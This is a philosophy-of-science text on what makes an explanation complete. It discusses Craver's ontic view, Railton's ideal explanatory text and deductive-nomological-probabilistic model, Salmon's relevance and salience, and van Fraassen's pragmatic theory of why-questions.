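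This is probably the strongest case for an explanatory standard outside our texts and minds. It accounts for much of how scientists criticise one another's models, and it makes sense of the idea that all the scientists in a field could be satisfied with an explanation and still be wrong about why something happens.

### Do causes explain before anyone describes them?

Critics reply that causes become explanations only when someone represents them. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen hold that explanation is essentially a cognitive activity, and that it involves representations of mechanisms, not the mechanisms themselves. Ions crossed membranes and caused action potentials long before there were any scientists, and saying that they also explained the action potentials seems to give "cause" a second name. Craver himself notes that the German verb *erklären* lacks the ambiguity of the English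 "explain" because it contains the idea of making something clear. That weakens any argument from what sounds natural in English.

Craver's remarks about undiscovered explanations are also less decisive than they look. In a footnote, he credits Ken Aizawa with observing that Hempel could accept such explanations. If an explanation is an argument that *would* make the event expectable, then some explanations are arguments that nobody has yet constructed, and others are too long for anyone to construct. Lewis's whole explanation is a proposition that no one will ever state. So one can hold that undiscovered explanations exist without holding that they consist of things in the world, such as ions. Craver's examples support the view that the correctness of an explanation doesn't depend on what we think, but Hempel had already said this about DN explanations.

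The other main objection is that a structure in the world cannot be better or worse as an explanation. Craver agrees that ontic explanations are not true or false, good or bad, or more or less complete: "They just are." This alone does not stop them from serving as a standard, since we judge maps by a coastline even though the coastline is not an accurate map of itself. But it does limit their use as a standard. We can compare a model with the world to find out whether it has a cause wrong or has included yellow fingers. It is much less clear that this comparison can show which of two accurate models is the better explanation.

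A further difficulty is that someone can accept that the full explanation is in the world and still not know what it includes. Craver says that the ontic explanation of a phenomenon consists of all and only the relevant features of the mechanism. The world contains many other features too, so we need an account of relevance to pick out the right ones, as Hitchcock's chalk example showed. Craver favours causes and mechanisms but allows that laws, symmetries, reasons or statistical relations might also count, and he regards the choice among them as the real philosophical dispute. Salmon and Railton both held the ontic conception but disagreed about how far explanations must be causal.

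### Are models explanations or descriptions of them?

The disagreement matters in practice because scientific models usually contain deliberate falsehoods. A model of a nerve fibre may treat it as a perfect cylinder, and a model of a sliding box may leave out friction. Peña and Wright observe that most discussions of such idealizations assume that models *are* explanations. If explanations are structures in the world, a model only represents one, and the debate about idealization concerns what makes a good representation.

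Craver welcomes this result. He finds it puzzling how a false model could be an explanation, but not how it could convey true information about one. For example, treating the nerve fibre as a cylinder makes other features of the mechanism easier to see. Panagiotis Karadimas, one of the critics whom Peña and Wright introduce, draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that some good explanations contain false propositions, and that the view that explanations are facts cannot account for them, while the view that explanations are representations can cover nearly every case. Eric Hochstein rejects the choice between these views and holds that every explanation has communicative, representational and ontic dimensions.

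The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Craver accepts that lectures and diagrams have to suit their audiences, and that nobody could communicate most mechanisms in full. Those who call models explanations can agree that a model that posits black holes in the cell fails. Michał Oleksowicz finds that much of the discussion has therefore shifted to norms, meaning what an explanation has to get right about the world and what it has to do for the people who use it.

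Peña and Wright think this puts the second question before the first, since nobody can sort good explanations from bad without knowing what explanations are. That seems too strong. Hempel's carpenter could judge the area of a circle without being able to define area, and physiologists can reject the black holes without deciding whether "explanation" refers to the ions or to the equations. But on either use of the word, physiologists do need some understanding of which features of the cell matter to the pulse.

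## Railton's ideal explanatory text

Peter Railton agreed with Salmon that explaining an event means showing how the world produced it, but he also thought Hempel was right about the importance of laws. Between 1978 and 1981 he worked out a view that keeps the DN model's deductions and adds the mechanisms behind the laws. These deductions and mechanisms belong to an ideal text, and the explanations people actually give only have to provide some information about that text.

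### A law without a mechanism

Whenever the barometer falls, the weather turns bad. The barometer is falling, so the weather will turn bad. This argument predicts the bad weather but does not explain it, because barometers have no effect on the weather. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, considers an improved version from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Whenever the barometer falls, the air pressure is falling, and whenever the air pressure falls, the weather turns bad. The barometer is falling, so the weather will turn bad.

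Jeffrey thought this version did explain the weather, since it cites a cause. Railton thinks the explanation is poor, because someone could accept every premise and still have no idea how a fall in pressure makes the weather worse. A better explanation would give the steps: air flows towards the region of low pressure, rises and cools, and its water vapour condenses into cloud and rain.

Salmon reports that Paul Humphreys pointed out that the improved version still reasons from an effect (the barometer's fall) to its cause (the fall in pressure). The barometer is our evidence that the pressure is falling, so it doesn't belong in the explanation.

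A forecaster could use the argument about air pressure to predict the weather, and someone who could change the pressure in a laboratory could use it to control the weather. We would still want to know how it works, so Railton concludes that explanation has a theoretical aim beyond prediction and control. He calls the DN model incomplete rather than mistaken. For Hempel, deducing the storm from a law about pressure would completely explain the storm, and deducing that law from the physics of air and water would be a separate explanation of the law. Railton counts both deductions as parts of one explanation, so his complete explanations are much larger than Hempel's. He admits that "an account of the mechanism" is a vague phrase and that such accounts can be more or less thorough.

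### A decay with a tiny probability

Railton developed the idea for events that happen by chance. His example is a nucleus of uranium-238 that emits an alpha particle, a cluster of two protons and two neutrons. Let λ be the decay constant of uranium-238, which measures how likely a nucleus is to decay per unit of time, and let τ be the length of some interval. Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, sets out the form of the explanation in five lines, which for this nucleus are:

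1. A derivation, from quantum theory, of the law in line 2.
2. Every uranium-238 nucleus has a probability of 1 − exp(−λτ) of emitting an alpha particle during any interval of length τ, unless outside radiation strikes it.
3. This was a uranium-238 nucleus at the start of the interval, and no outside radiation struck it.
4. So this nucleus had a probability of 1 − exp(−λτ) of emitting an alpha particle during the interval.
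5. (And it did emit one.)

Railton calls this the deductive-nomological-probabilistic model. The first line supplies the mechanism. An alpha particle in uranium-238 has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts, but the barrier that holds it in the nucleus is about 24.2 million electronvolts high, so according to classical physics the particle can never get out. But solving the quantum wave equation for this case gives a small probability that the particle is outside the barrier. This is called tunnelling, and it occurs in many other systems. With some simplifying assumptions about the inside of the nucleus, the calculation gives the value of λ.

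Railton puts the mean life of uranium-238 at 6.5 billion years. The decay constant is 1 divided by the mean life, or about 1.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year. The probability that a given nucleus decays within a year is therefore 1 − exp(−1.54 × 10⁻¹⁰). Since 1 − exp(−x) is almost exactly x when x is this small, the probability is about 1 in 6.5 billion. Decays are still easy to observe, because a gram of uranium-238 contains about 2.5 × 10²¹ nuclei, and about 12,000 of them decay every second.

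Lines 2 to 4 are an ordinary DN argument, but its conclusion is only that the nucleus had a certain probability of decaying. The decay itself, in line 5, does not follow from the earlier lines. Railton thinks it shouldn't, since an event that followed from earlier conditions and laws would not have happened by chance. He concludes that explanations are accounts, and that arguments are the main part of an account but need not be the whole of it. Line 5 also lets us link one explanation to the next. To explain a mark that the alpha particle left on a photographic plate, we have to start from the fact that the nucleus decayed, because its probability of decaying would let us infer only that a mark was very unlikely.

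Railton needs only the requirement that the premises be true, not Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity. Suppose physicists discovered that uranium-238 nuclei come in two types with different decay constants. According to line 2, *every* uranium-238 nucleus has the same probability, so line 2 would turn out to have been false all along. The explanation would have seemed correct given what people knew, but it would not have been correct. Hempel had claimed only for DN explanations that their correctness does not depend on what people know, and Railton extends this claim to explanations of chance events.

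How precisely the explanandum is stated matters here, as it did for the position of Mars. About 23 per cent of the alpha particles from uranium-238 have slightly less energy than the rest. As far as physicists can tell, the nuclei that emit them are no different beforehand. The five lines explain why this nucleus emitted an alpha particle, but not the narrower, less probable fact that it emitted one with the higher energy.

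All this assumes that a single nucleus has an objective probability of decaying, whatever happens to other nuclei. Railton interprets this probability as a propensity, a physical tendency of a certain strength. He concedes that propensities are notoriously unclear and that his model fails if nobody can make sense of them or of something similar.

### Why the probability can be low

Suppose a wheel of fortune has 99 red stops and one black one, and stops entirely at random. On Hempel's model, we can explain why the wheel stopped on red, which had a probability of 0.99, but not why it stopped on black or at a particular red stop, since each of those had a probability of only 0.01. Railton says that all these outcomes have the same kind of explanation: the wheel had a certain probability of stopping there, and by chance it did.

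A factor can belong in the explanation even when it made the outcome less likely. In a case Railton borrows from Nancy Cartwright, someone sprays a patch of milkweed with herbicide. A healthy plant has a probability of .9999 of surviving the next 24 hours, and a plant with a full dose has a probability of .05. The next day, one plant that got a full dose is still alive. Railton explains its survival by saying that the spray left it with a .05 chance of surviving and that, by chance, it survived.

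Most people would say that the plant survived *despite* the spray, and Railton agrees that it would be strained to call the spraying a cause of its survival. On Humphreys's account, as Salmon describes it, something happens *because of* the causes that contributed to it and *despite* those that counteracted it. On either view, a complete account should mention the spray. Otherwise, we would think that the plant had been almost certain to survive, and would not know how lucky it was.

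Someone may still ask why the plant survived rather than died. Railton replies, as Salmon did about patients in the same group, that a chance outcome has no such reason. So an explanation can be complete without answering every why-question.

In *Explanation and Metaphysical Controversy*, a later essay, Railton suggests that Hempel's requirement of high probability makes sense for a determinist. If every event has sufficient causes, a statistical explanation stands in for a deductive one not yet found, and a probability near 1 is a sign that little is missing. If some events happen by chance, a low probability need not mean that anything is missing. Railton does not claim to have proved that Hempel reasoned this way. He argues that our ideas about explanation, and our intuitions about examples, depend on our general picture of the world.

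Once we allow low probabilities in explanations, they appear nearly everywhere. Suppose a light goes out because someone opens the only circuit that supplies it. If enough atoms near the light had undergone beta decay (another kind of radioactive decay) at the right moment, the electrons they emitted could have kept it glowing. Railton therefore accepts that the explanation of why the light went out is probabilistic. Someone repairing the lamp doesn't need to know this, so even in such a simple case a complete explanation contains much that would be useless to the person asking.

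### Explanatory information

Scientists seldom give all five lines. They say that a muon (a short-lived particle) decayed because it was unstable, or that a lobster is blue because of a rare mutation. In 1981 Railton decided that it would be far too strict for his model to imply that these are not explanations. He also did not want to say, as Hempel did, that the speaker implicitly asserts that there are laws. He proposed a continuum that runs from the ideal text, with everything the five lines require, to statements that contain no explanatory information at all.

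A statement contains explanatory information about why something happened if it would help us answer questions about the ideal text correctly, and so reduce our uncertainty about what the text contains. Railton assumes that we understand all the terms in the text but know nothing about its structure or details. He compares the way a statement gives information about the text to the way a summary gives information about a novel. He takes the phrase "explanatory information" from David Lewis, who judges explanations by what they convey about an event's causal history.

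Railton's examples run roughly in this order, from least to most informative:

| Explanation | Information about the ideal text |
|---|---|
| The muon decayed because it was unstable. | The decay came from a disposition of the muon and not from a collision. |
| The Geiger counter is clicking because the rock contains uranium. | One central factor |
| The lobster is blue because of a random and very rare mutation. | The kind of chance process, and a rough idea of the probability |
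| The milkweed had a .05 chance of surviving the spray and, by chance, survived. | An important factor and an exact probability |
| The uranium nucleus decayed in accordance with the decay law, which follows from quantum theory. | The law and an outline of its derivation |
| A full textbook treatment of alpha decay | Detailed derivations, with models of the mechanism |

The order seems sensible, but Railton reaches it by judgement. Each explanation concerns a different event with its own ideal text, and he has no unit for comparing them. He says he knows of no satisfactory theory of this kind of information. He also includes trivial cases, such as the remark that the text has more than a hundred words, and ranks them at the bottom.

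Railton also uses the idea of explanatory information to say what statistics contribute when the process behind them is deterministic. Workers in cotton mills have unusually high rates of brown lung disease, and the disease is correlated with cotton fibre in the air. If the fibre produces the disease deterministically, the correlation is not a law of chance and has no place in a five-line explanation. But if the fibre is a cause, someone who cites the correlation is pointing to an important element of the ideal text. Railton argues similarly about statistical explanations of how gases behave.

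Railton's account develops the reading of Hempel's reply to Scriven on which "I knocked over the ink" only points towards a longer argument. The speaker need not know any laws or believe that there are any, as long as what she says is true and informative about the ideal explanatory text.

### The whole story of a causal process

For events that don't happen by chance, Railton keeps the DN model as the basic structure of the ideal text, which serves as a "yardstick" for actual explanations. The model no longer determines what every explanation must contain.

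The ideal text for the outcome of a causal process would give a law-based account of every cause in the network that led to it and every link between those causes. It would also describe the mechanisms in full and derive all the laws from theory. Railton says that the text is "closed under relations of causal dependence, reduction, and supervenience", which means that whenever it includes one thing, it also includes whatever stands in any of those relations to it.

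The ink on Scriven's carpet can show what each relation adds.

- *Causal dependence.* The ink spilled because a knee hit the table, so the text includes the knock. It also includes whatever the knock depended on, such as the decision to reach for the dictionary, and whatever that depended on, and so on back.
- *Reduction.* If the flow of a liquid is nothing more than the movement of its molecules, the text describes the molecules as well as the flow.
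- *Supervenience.* One set of facts supervenes on another if there can be no difference in the first without some difference in the second. The shape of the stain could not be different unless some of the ink's molecules were in different places, so the text includes their positions too.

Railton's ideal text deals with several of the difficulties about what a complete explanation should contain. Railton can include every true version of the long argument behind the remark about the ink, provided it describes how the ink came to spill, so he doesn't have to choose one level of description. The text for Hempel's copper rod covers the heating and the stress, because the rod's length depended on both, but leaves out the rod's colour. Hempel's worry about the endless aspects of the eruption of Vesuvius doesn't arise in the same form, because the text explains a stated fact rather than everything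 about an event.

Hempel had also pointed out that an account that explained all its own premises would never end. Railton accepts that the text may be infinite. It would be infinite if time had no beginning, or if we could divide any stretch of time without limit. If time is continuous, the text may even have to be *non-denumerably* infinite, so even an endless list could not include everything in it. This may overstate how long the text must be, since a single equation can describe a planet's position at every instant of its orbit. "Text" is clearly a metaphor, since nobody could write it down and it may not consist of sentences in any ordinary language.

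Even an infinite text does not explain everything. In 1981, physicists could not explain why there is positive and negative charge but no negative gravity, or why mass-energy is conserved. If these are basic facts or laws, the ideal text does not explain why they hold. Railton calls the text the whole story "relative to a correct theory of the lawful dependencies of the world". The text is complete because nothing further explains the event, even if some of what it contains has no explanation.

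### Is the ideal absurd?

Railton himself raises the obvious objection that such a text can hardly be the ideal of scientific explanation when no scientist has ever tried to write one and it is hard to believe that anyone would want one.

Railton replies that the ideal is to be able, at least in principle, to produce any part of the text, rather than to produce all of it. Different scientists care about different parts, and together their interests cover almost all of it. A chemist may not care where the chemicals on the bench came from, but a cosmologist may want to know how those substances first formed, a geologist how they spread over the earth's surface, and an evolutionary biologist how chemists came to exist. If we could not fill in some link even in principle, Railton says, we do not completely understand what happened.

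This is a good reply to the charge that nobody wants the text, since every part of it is probably something that some scientist would want at some point. It gives less support to using the text to judge single explanations. Being able to produce any part of the text is a measure of how well a person or a whole science *understands* an event, but Railton agrees that people who could supply unlimited explanatory information should still fit what they say to the occasion. A doctor who knows a great deal about a disease may give a patient a better explanation by telling less of it. If so, how good an explanation is does not depend only on how much of the text it conveys.

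Railton also concedes that we often know too little about the ideal text to say how much explanatory information an explanation carries. He thinks this is no fault in his account, because philosophers cannot be expected to answer questions that science has not answered yet. It is enough for the account to define what explanatory information would be. Whether an explanation answers questions about the text correctly is then a matter of fact, even if nobody can tell. Salmon takes a similar position on complete statistical partitions. This position keeps the ideal objective, but when we know too little about the text, we can't use it to find out which of two explanations is better. We have to judge them by the evidence we have and by what we already expect of an explanation.

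### Causes that never got to act

In another group of counterexamples to the DN model, something else brings about the effect before the cited cause can. In Peter Achinstein's example, Jones eats a pound of arsenic, and everyone who eats a pound of arsenic dies within 24 hours. It follows that Jones dies within 24 hours, and he does, but a bus kills him before the poison takes effect. The DN argument has true premises and a true conclusion but gives the wrong explanation.

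Gluck and Gimbel (1997), in *An Intervening Cause Counterexample to Railton's DNP Model of Explanation*, argue that the usual form of the intervening-cause objection does not work against Railton's model for chance events. They offer a new version that they think does. If they are right, an account can meet all the conditions of Railton's model and still fail to explain, as is also true of Hempel's model.

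Railton's model has some protection against simple cases. The uranium law applies only to nuclei that no outside radiation strikes, and according to line 3, none struck this one. If a stray particle had broken up the nucleus, line 3 would be false. But the protection depends on stating the right exceptions. Suppose a sprayed milkweed has a .95 chance of dying within 24 hours, and it does die in that time, but only because a gardener digs it up. An account that mentions the spray, the probability and the death looks complete but gets the cause of death wrong. Railton could answer that the law it relies on is false as stated, because it makes no exception for plants that gardeners dig up. That answer works only if we can say, for every law, what would count as interference.

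The full text that Railton described in 1981 handles this case better because it contains every link in the causal network, together with the mechanisms. If we traced the effects of the arsenic through Jones's body, we would find some damage but no path from there to his death, whereas the path from the bus would be complete. So a case of this kind may show that the five lines are not sufficient for an explanation without showing that anything is wrong with the ideal text. However, the five lines were supposed to need only true premises and valid logic. The ideal text gets Jones's death right because it includes the causes that actually produced it, and to describe that text we must already know the difference between those causes and the ones that something else cut off.

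Railton's remarks about correlations offer another possible defence. He says an explanation that misses an intervening factor may be much weaker but can still pick out something that played *some* causal role. This would apply to the cotton fibre if it harms the lungs through an undetected substance, but not to the arsenic, which played no part in Jones's death.

### Explanations that are not causal

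Railton had already worked out a broader version of the text in his 1980 dissertation, which Salmon thought possibly the best work on scientific explanation since Hempel's *Aspects*. According to Salmon, the dissertation distinguishes three kinds of explanation of particular facts. Causal explanations describe the network of causes that led to the fact. Dispositional explanations cite a tendency, such as that of a uranium nucleus to decay. Structural explanations cite laws about what can exist together, such as Archimedes' principle, the conservation laws and the Pauli exclusion principle, which does not allow two electrons to be in the same quantum state. Each kind has its own ideal text, and an "encyclopedic" text combines them when a fact needs more than one kind of explanation.

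Railton differs most from Salmon and Lewis on structural explanations. Lewis had to argue that the explanation of why a collapsing star stops gives information about causes, but Railton can accept it as a structural explanation. The explanation of why the water level stays the same as ice melts looks like another. Salmon thought many structural explanations would turn out to be causal, but he admitted he was far from sure that all of them would. He said he would have given them much more attention in his 1984 book if he had read Railton's dissertation first.

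The historian Tor Egil Førland takes this further in *Values, Objectivity, and Explanation in Historiography*. He argues that the ideal text has room not only for causes and structures but also for the intentions of historical agents and for functional explanations, which explain a practice by what it does for a society. On his view, historians can explain events without citing laws, as long as they reduce our uncertainty about what the events were due to. Van Bouwel and Weber (2008), in *A pragmatist defense of non-relativistic explanatory pluralism in history and social science*, agree that there are many legitimate kinds of explanation, but think the different interests of people who ask for explanations are a better argument for this.

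A text this inclusive matches scientific practice better, but it is harder to specify. The rule for the causal text is to include whatever the outcome causally depended on. According to Salmon, the parts of the encyclopedic text have in common that each shows what features of the world the fact is "due to". That is true of any correct explanation, so we can't use it to settle disputed cases. Two historians who disagree about whether a ritual exists because it holds a community together will also disagree about whether its existence is *due to* that effect.

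In *A Metaphysically Neutral Theory of Singular Scientific Explanation*, Cuffaro (2008) accepts the main parts of Railton's model but objects that it commits us to a hard form of reductionism and to propensities. He thinks a theory of explanation should leave such questions open. The objection about propensities seems fair, since Railton himself says that his model of chance events depends on them or on something similar. The objection about reductionism is less clear. Closure under reduction requires the ideal text to include whatever a fact reduces to. If some biological fact does not reduce to physics, the requirement adds nothing, and the text is still complete.

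In his later essay, Railton doubts that any theory of explanation could be neutral in Cuffaro's sense. He also argues that better explanations cannot be distinguished from worse ones by how well they unify what they explain. Suppose all the lights in an office block go out and its air conditioning stops at the same moment. A failed transformer would explain both, but it is possible, though extremely unlikely, that every lamp and motor broke down independently. If they did, the transformer explanation is more unifying but no better, because it is false.

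Railton's example shows that unification cannot make up for falsehood. But Hempel's two explanations of the melting ice were both true, and he preferred the one that also covered boats and marble. Railton's example doesn't count against that preference, so unification might still be a reason to prefer one of two explanations that both agree with the ideal text.

### Salmon's use of the text

By 1989 Salmon had come to think that the ideal text could settle much of a long dispute. Hempel, Railton and Salmon had tried to say what explanations are, independently of who asks for them. Scriven, Bas van Fraassen and others had stressed that explanations answer people's questions, and complained that the objective accounts put far too much into an explanation. Salmon proposed that the two sides were describing different things. The ideal text contains everything objectively relevant to the event,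 regardless of people's interests. When someone asks for an explanation, their interests and background knowledge determine which part of the text is salient and how much detail they need.

The proposal also solved a problem for Salmon, who had realised that a complete statistical partition would usually have too many groups for anyone to use. If the partition belongs to the ideal text, nobody has to state all of it, and researchers can refer to the parts they need to support a causal claim. Salmon admitted that he and others had hoped the complete account would be much simpler than Railton's.

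Salmon used the ideal text especially against purely pragmatic accounts. According to Lloyd and Anderson (1993) in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, he objected that such accounts have no place for objective relations of relevance. His example is an astrologer who explains the date of President Kennedy's death by the positions of the stars and planets when Kennedy was born. This might satisfy someone who believes in astrology, but Salmon rejects it because it matches nothing in the ideal text, whatever anyone's interests are.

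The division between relevance and salience is useful, but the ideal text, like Salmon's causal network, does not determine what makes a factor relevant. The planets are missing from the ideal text of Kennedy's death because they made no difference to when he died. We have to find that out, and learn that astrology is mistaken, by studying the world rather than by reading the text.

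## The view that a complete explanation exists only relative to a question

Salmon held that people's interests determine which part of the ideal explanatory text they need, but not what the text contains. In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) argues that there is no explanation until someone asks a question. Even an omniscient being, he argues, would have no explanations if it had no particular interests and never thought of Caesar's death as an assassination or as a multiple stabbing, because no why-question would arise for it. If it did have interests, its why-questions would depend on context as much as ours do, though it would always have the information to answer them. That information would be an explanation only in relation to a question, just as a person is a neighbour only in relation to someone else.

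For van Fraassen, explanation is a relation between a theory, a fact and a context. The theory need not be true. We can say that Newton's theory explains the tides even though it is incorrect. Hempel and Railton would both reject this, since they require true premises.

### The parts of a why-question

"Why did Adam eat the apple?" can ask why it was Adam who ate it, why he chose the apple over the other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" may explain why he didn't hand it back, but it doesn't explain why he chose an apple. Van Fraassen therefore gives a why-question three parts:

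- The *topic* is the explanandum, for example that Adam ate the apple.
- The *contrast class* is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, for example that he ate the apple, that he ate a pear, and so on.
- The *relevance relation* determines what kind of reason the questioner wants.

His main example of the contrast class is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, though most of them do not. Suppose that one in ten of them develops it. A mother asks why her eldest son, the mayor, has paresis when his brothers do not. The right answer is that he had untreated syphilis and they didn't, so his probability of getting paresis was 0.1 and theirs was zero. Now suppose that someone asks why the mayor has paresis just after learning that everyone in his country club has untreated syphilis. The words and the facts about the mayor are the same as before, but the contrast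 is now with the other members, who all had the same probability of 0.1. His syphilis therefore no longer answers the question, and doctors have no other answer.

This need not conflict with Hempel's or Railton's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a contrast only states more exactly which fact we want explained, and any theory can allow people to want different facts explained. The idea of a complete explanation would be hard to defend if interests also affected whether a given explanans explains a fully stated explanandum.

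The relevance relation seems to make completeness relative to the question. If a conductor in a power station warps during a short circuit, someone who asks why may want to know the events that led up to it, such as an operator closing the wrong switch. Someone who already knows those events may want to know the standing conditions that let them warp the metal, such as a magnetic field. A third person may think the warping serves some purpose in the station and want to know what it is.

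An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". According to van Fraassen, someone who gives such an answer claims that the topic P is true, that the other members of the contrast class X are false and that A is true. The word "because" means only that A bears the relevance relation to P and X, not that a law or any kind of necessity connects them.

Some why-questions should be rejected rather than answered. In van Fraassen's sense, a question *arises* if the accepted background knowledge implies that its topic is true and the alternatives are false, and does not rule out every relevant answer. Aristotle's followers asked Galileo's followers why a body keeps its velocity when no force acts on it, and later physicists rejected the question. They also reject the question of why a uranium atom decayed at one moment rather than slightly later. Railton said that an explanation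 of the decay can be complete without answering this question. For van Fraassen, the question does not arise if accepted physics rules out every answer.

### How to judge an answer

We judge answers against what we already accept, but we have to set some of it aside. Anyone who asks why something happened knows that it did, so relative to everything they know, its probability is already 1 and no answer could raise it. Van Fraassen says that the context determines how much we set aside. He adds that rival theories of explanation need such a selection too, and that nobody can say much about how to make it.

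He then asks how probable the answer is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other answers. An answer can favour the topic even while making it less probable. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes. Before the answer, the actual outcome and nine others each have a probability of 0.099, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.01. After the answer, the actual outcome has a probability of 0.090 and every other outcome has about 0.0009. The actual outcome is now slightly less probable than before, but it used to be only as probable as the nine others and is now about 99 times as probable as any of them.

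This test and Railton's account give different results for a plant that survives a dose of herbicide. The spray made survival less likely, so "because I sprayed it" is a poor answer to why the plant is alive. Railton thought a complete account should still mention the spray. Both results seem right, because someone who wants to know everything that affected the plant's chances is asking for more than a reason why it lived.

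Comparing answers can show that one makes another irrelevant. Suppose a university rejects Janet's application, and it admits a smaller share of women than of men. Her sex then seems to make her rejection more likely. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women apply more often to the departments that admit the fewest people. Once we know that Janet applied to the history department, learning that she is a woman doesn't change her chances, so the department is the better answer to why she was rejected.

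Van Fraassen gives no formula for combining these tests and doubts that a single measure would be worth having. He says he is less confident about this part of his theory than about his account of questions.

### The tower and the shadow

None of these tests explains why the length of a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. Given the sun's angle, the shadow's length entails the height, so it favours that height as strongly as possible. Van Fraassen thinks it fails as an explanation because it usually doesn't bear the relevance relation the questioner has in mind. If so, a shadow should explain a height in some contexts, and he tells a story to provide one.

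The narrator is having tea on the terrace of an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, when the shadow of a tower creeps towards them. He asks why the tower has to cast such a long shadow. The Chevalier says that he built it in 1930 on the spot where an ancestor had greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old that year. The height, the sun and the laws of light then determine the length of the shadow. That night a maid tells the narrator that this is untrue. She says the tower marks the place where the Chevalier killed a maid he loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, and "that is why the tower had to be so high".

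Critics, including Philip Kitcher and Salmon, reply that the Chevalier's desire for a shadow of that length explains the tower's height in the maid's account, even though the shadow itself seems to. He had the desire before the tower existed. Van Fraassen himself says that the relevant factor in the maid's explanation is a person's desires, which makes the objection hard to resist. The story shows that an answer to a question about a tower's height can mention a shadow, but not that the direction of causal explanation depends on who is asking.

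### Astrology and Kennedy's death

Kitcher and Salmon also made a more general objection in 1987. Van Fraassen's formal definition puts no limits on the relevance relation, so we can choose one that connects any two statements. They concluded that, in a suitably chosen context, any true statement could be the only explanation of any other.

Kitcher and Salmon use Salmon's example of an astrologer who explains the date of President Kennedy's death by the stars and planets. The topic is that Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the alternatives are that he died on other days of that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the heavens then counts as a relevant answer. They thought van Fraassen could not exclude this answer when he evaluates answers either, because the description is consistent with everything science accepts.

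Alan Richardson replied in 1992 that they had misread van Fraassen, and Lloyd and Anderson develop the reply. Van Fraassen says that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context only chooses among the factors that pass this test. Modern science does not recognise astral influence, so we should reject the astrologer's question and need not evaluate any answer to it.

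This is a fair reading of that passage, but the restriction does not appear in the formal definition. Van Fraassen even says that if someone asked for the events leading up to the conductor's warping, witches' spells would count as relevant, since the evaluation of answers comes later. He seems to have two ways of excluding bad explanations and not to have settled which should exclude what. Either would probably exclude the planets' positions as an explanation of Kennedy's death, because according to accepted science his chance of dying that day was the same wherever they were. The shadow is harder to exclude because it does entail the pole's height. To exclude it, van Fraassen has to take the direction of explanation from accepted science, which must already include the claim that shadows depend on poles and not the other way round.

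The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes another problem with van Fraassen's theory. If a scientific explanation is simply one that uses accepted science and an accepted relevance relation, the theory cannot help scientists who agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains something. Van Fraassen's defenders can answer that no theory of explanation could settle such disputes in general.

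### Do the answers fit into one text?

Van Fraassen also argues against the hope of collecting every good answer in a single ideal text. He uses an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, in which a man dies in a road accident. A doctor gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a city planner as the tall shrubbery at the corner. Lewis thought that people who give different answers like these are picking out different parts of the same causal history. Van Fraassen thinks the answers can't simply be combined, because the planner treats the bad brakes as given and considers what would have happened without the shrubbery, while the carriage-builder treats the shrubbery as given and considers what would have happened with better brakes.

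Van Fraassen supports this with an example about a fuse. Suppose I know that a fuse leads to a barrel of gunpowder, and I say, "If Tom lit that fuse, there would be an explosion." You know that Tom is careful and would disconnect any fuse before lighting it, and you say, "If Tom lit that fuse, there would be no explosion." We don't contradict each other, because I hold the fuse's connection to the barrel fixed and you hold Tom's caution fixed. Van Fraassen concludes that nothing in science makes one of us right. This is a problem for Lewis's causal history and any ideal made up of difference-makers, since we identify difference-makers by asking what would have happened without them.

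The example doesn't establish that much. We can both say what we are holding fixed, and then the context no longer matters. It is simply true that lighting a fuse connected to gunpowder would cause an explosion. Van Fraassen allows that science implies such fully specified statements but thinks they are useless for explanation. Their uselessness is hard to accept in the case of Mars, where we can use Newton's laws to calculate how its position would differ if its starting speed were different but its other starting conditions were the same.

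A complete text could therefore include both the planner's claim and the carriage-builder's, as long as it states what each holds fixed. It would be a store of answers to every fully specified question, much like the information that van Fraassen grants to the omniscient being. Whether or not we call this store an explanation, we would have to know which question we want answered before we could compare the planner's explanation with the carriage-builder's, and we could not learn that from the store.

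### Does the ideal text change anything in practice?

Lloyd and Anderson argue that scientists would do exactly the same things with or without an ideal text. To accept or reject requests for explanation, give explanations, or evaluate them, scientists need to know which factors are really relevant. They can't look this up in the ideal text, and their only guide to what it contains is current science. But van Fraassen's account already includes accepted science in the context of a question, so it gives any guidance the text could give.

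In their example, a study of smoking and lung cancer includes a group in which only one person developed the disease. Bill asks why that person developed it, and wants an answer in terms of smoking history. Jane accepts a biomedical theory on which smoking matters, and she answers that the person smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick firmly believes that smoking is irrelevant. He may reject Bill's question if he justifiably holds a scientific theory that supports this belief. If he believes it because a tarot reader told him, he has no right to reject the question and can at most say that he doesn't know the answer.

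A realist, who thinks that relevance does not depend on what anyone accepts, will ask what happens if Dick's theory is justified but false. Dick has then followed all the rules and still made a mistake. We can identify the mistake by using the ideal text, which includes the person's smoking whether or not it is relevant according to Dick's theory. More generally, we can sensibly say that some of the explanations we accept today are probably wrong, although we don't know which.

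Lloyd and Anderson discuss a similar demand. A realist may ask why a given explanation is scientifically correct, and answer by appealing to facts about the ideal text. Van Fraassen's kind of empiricist rejects the question, just as she rejects the demand to explain why there are observable regularities at all. Lloyd and Anderson say that an account of explanation is the wrong place to look for a decisive argument for or against realism, and they do not claim to have refuted it.

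Their argument is convincing about practice, but it doesn't establish more than that. We also learn the distance to the sun only through current theory, and current theory could still be wrong about it. An empiricist can describe some mistakes without an ideal text. Van Fraassen requires an answer to be true, so an explanation that cites smoking by someone who never smoked is wrong even if everyone accepts it. Mistakes about relevance are harder for him to describe. He says that explanatory factors come from those "which are (or which the scientific theory lists as) objectively relevant". If being listed by the theory is enough, Dick made no mistake. If relevance is instead a matter of fact, van Fraassen already has the objective relevance that Salmon said was missing.

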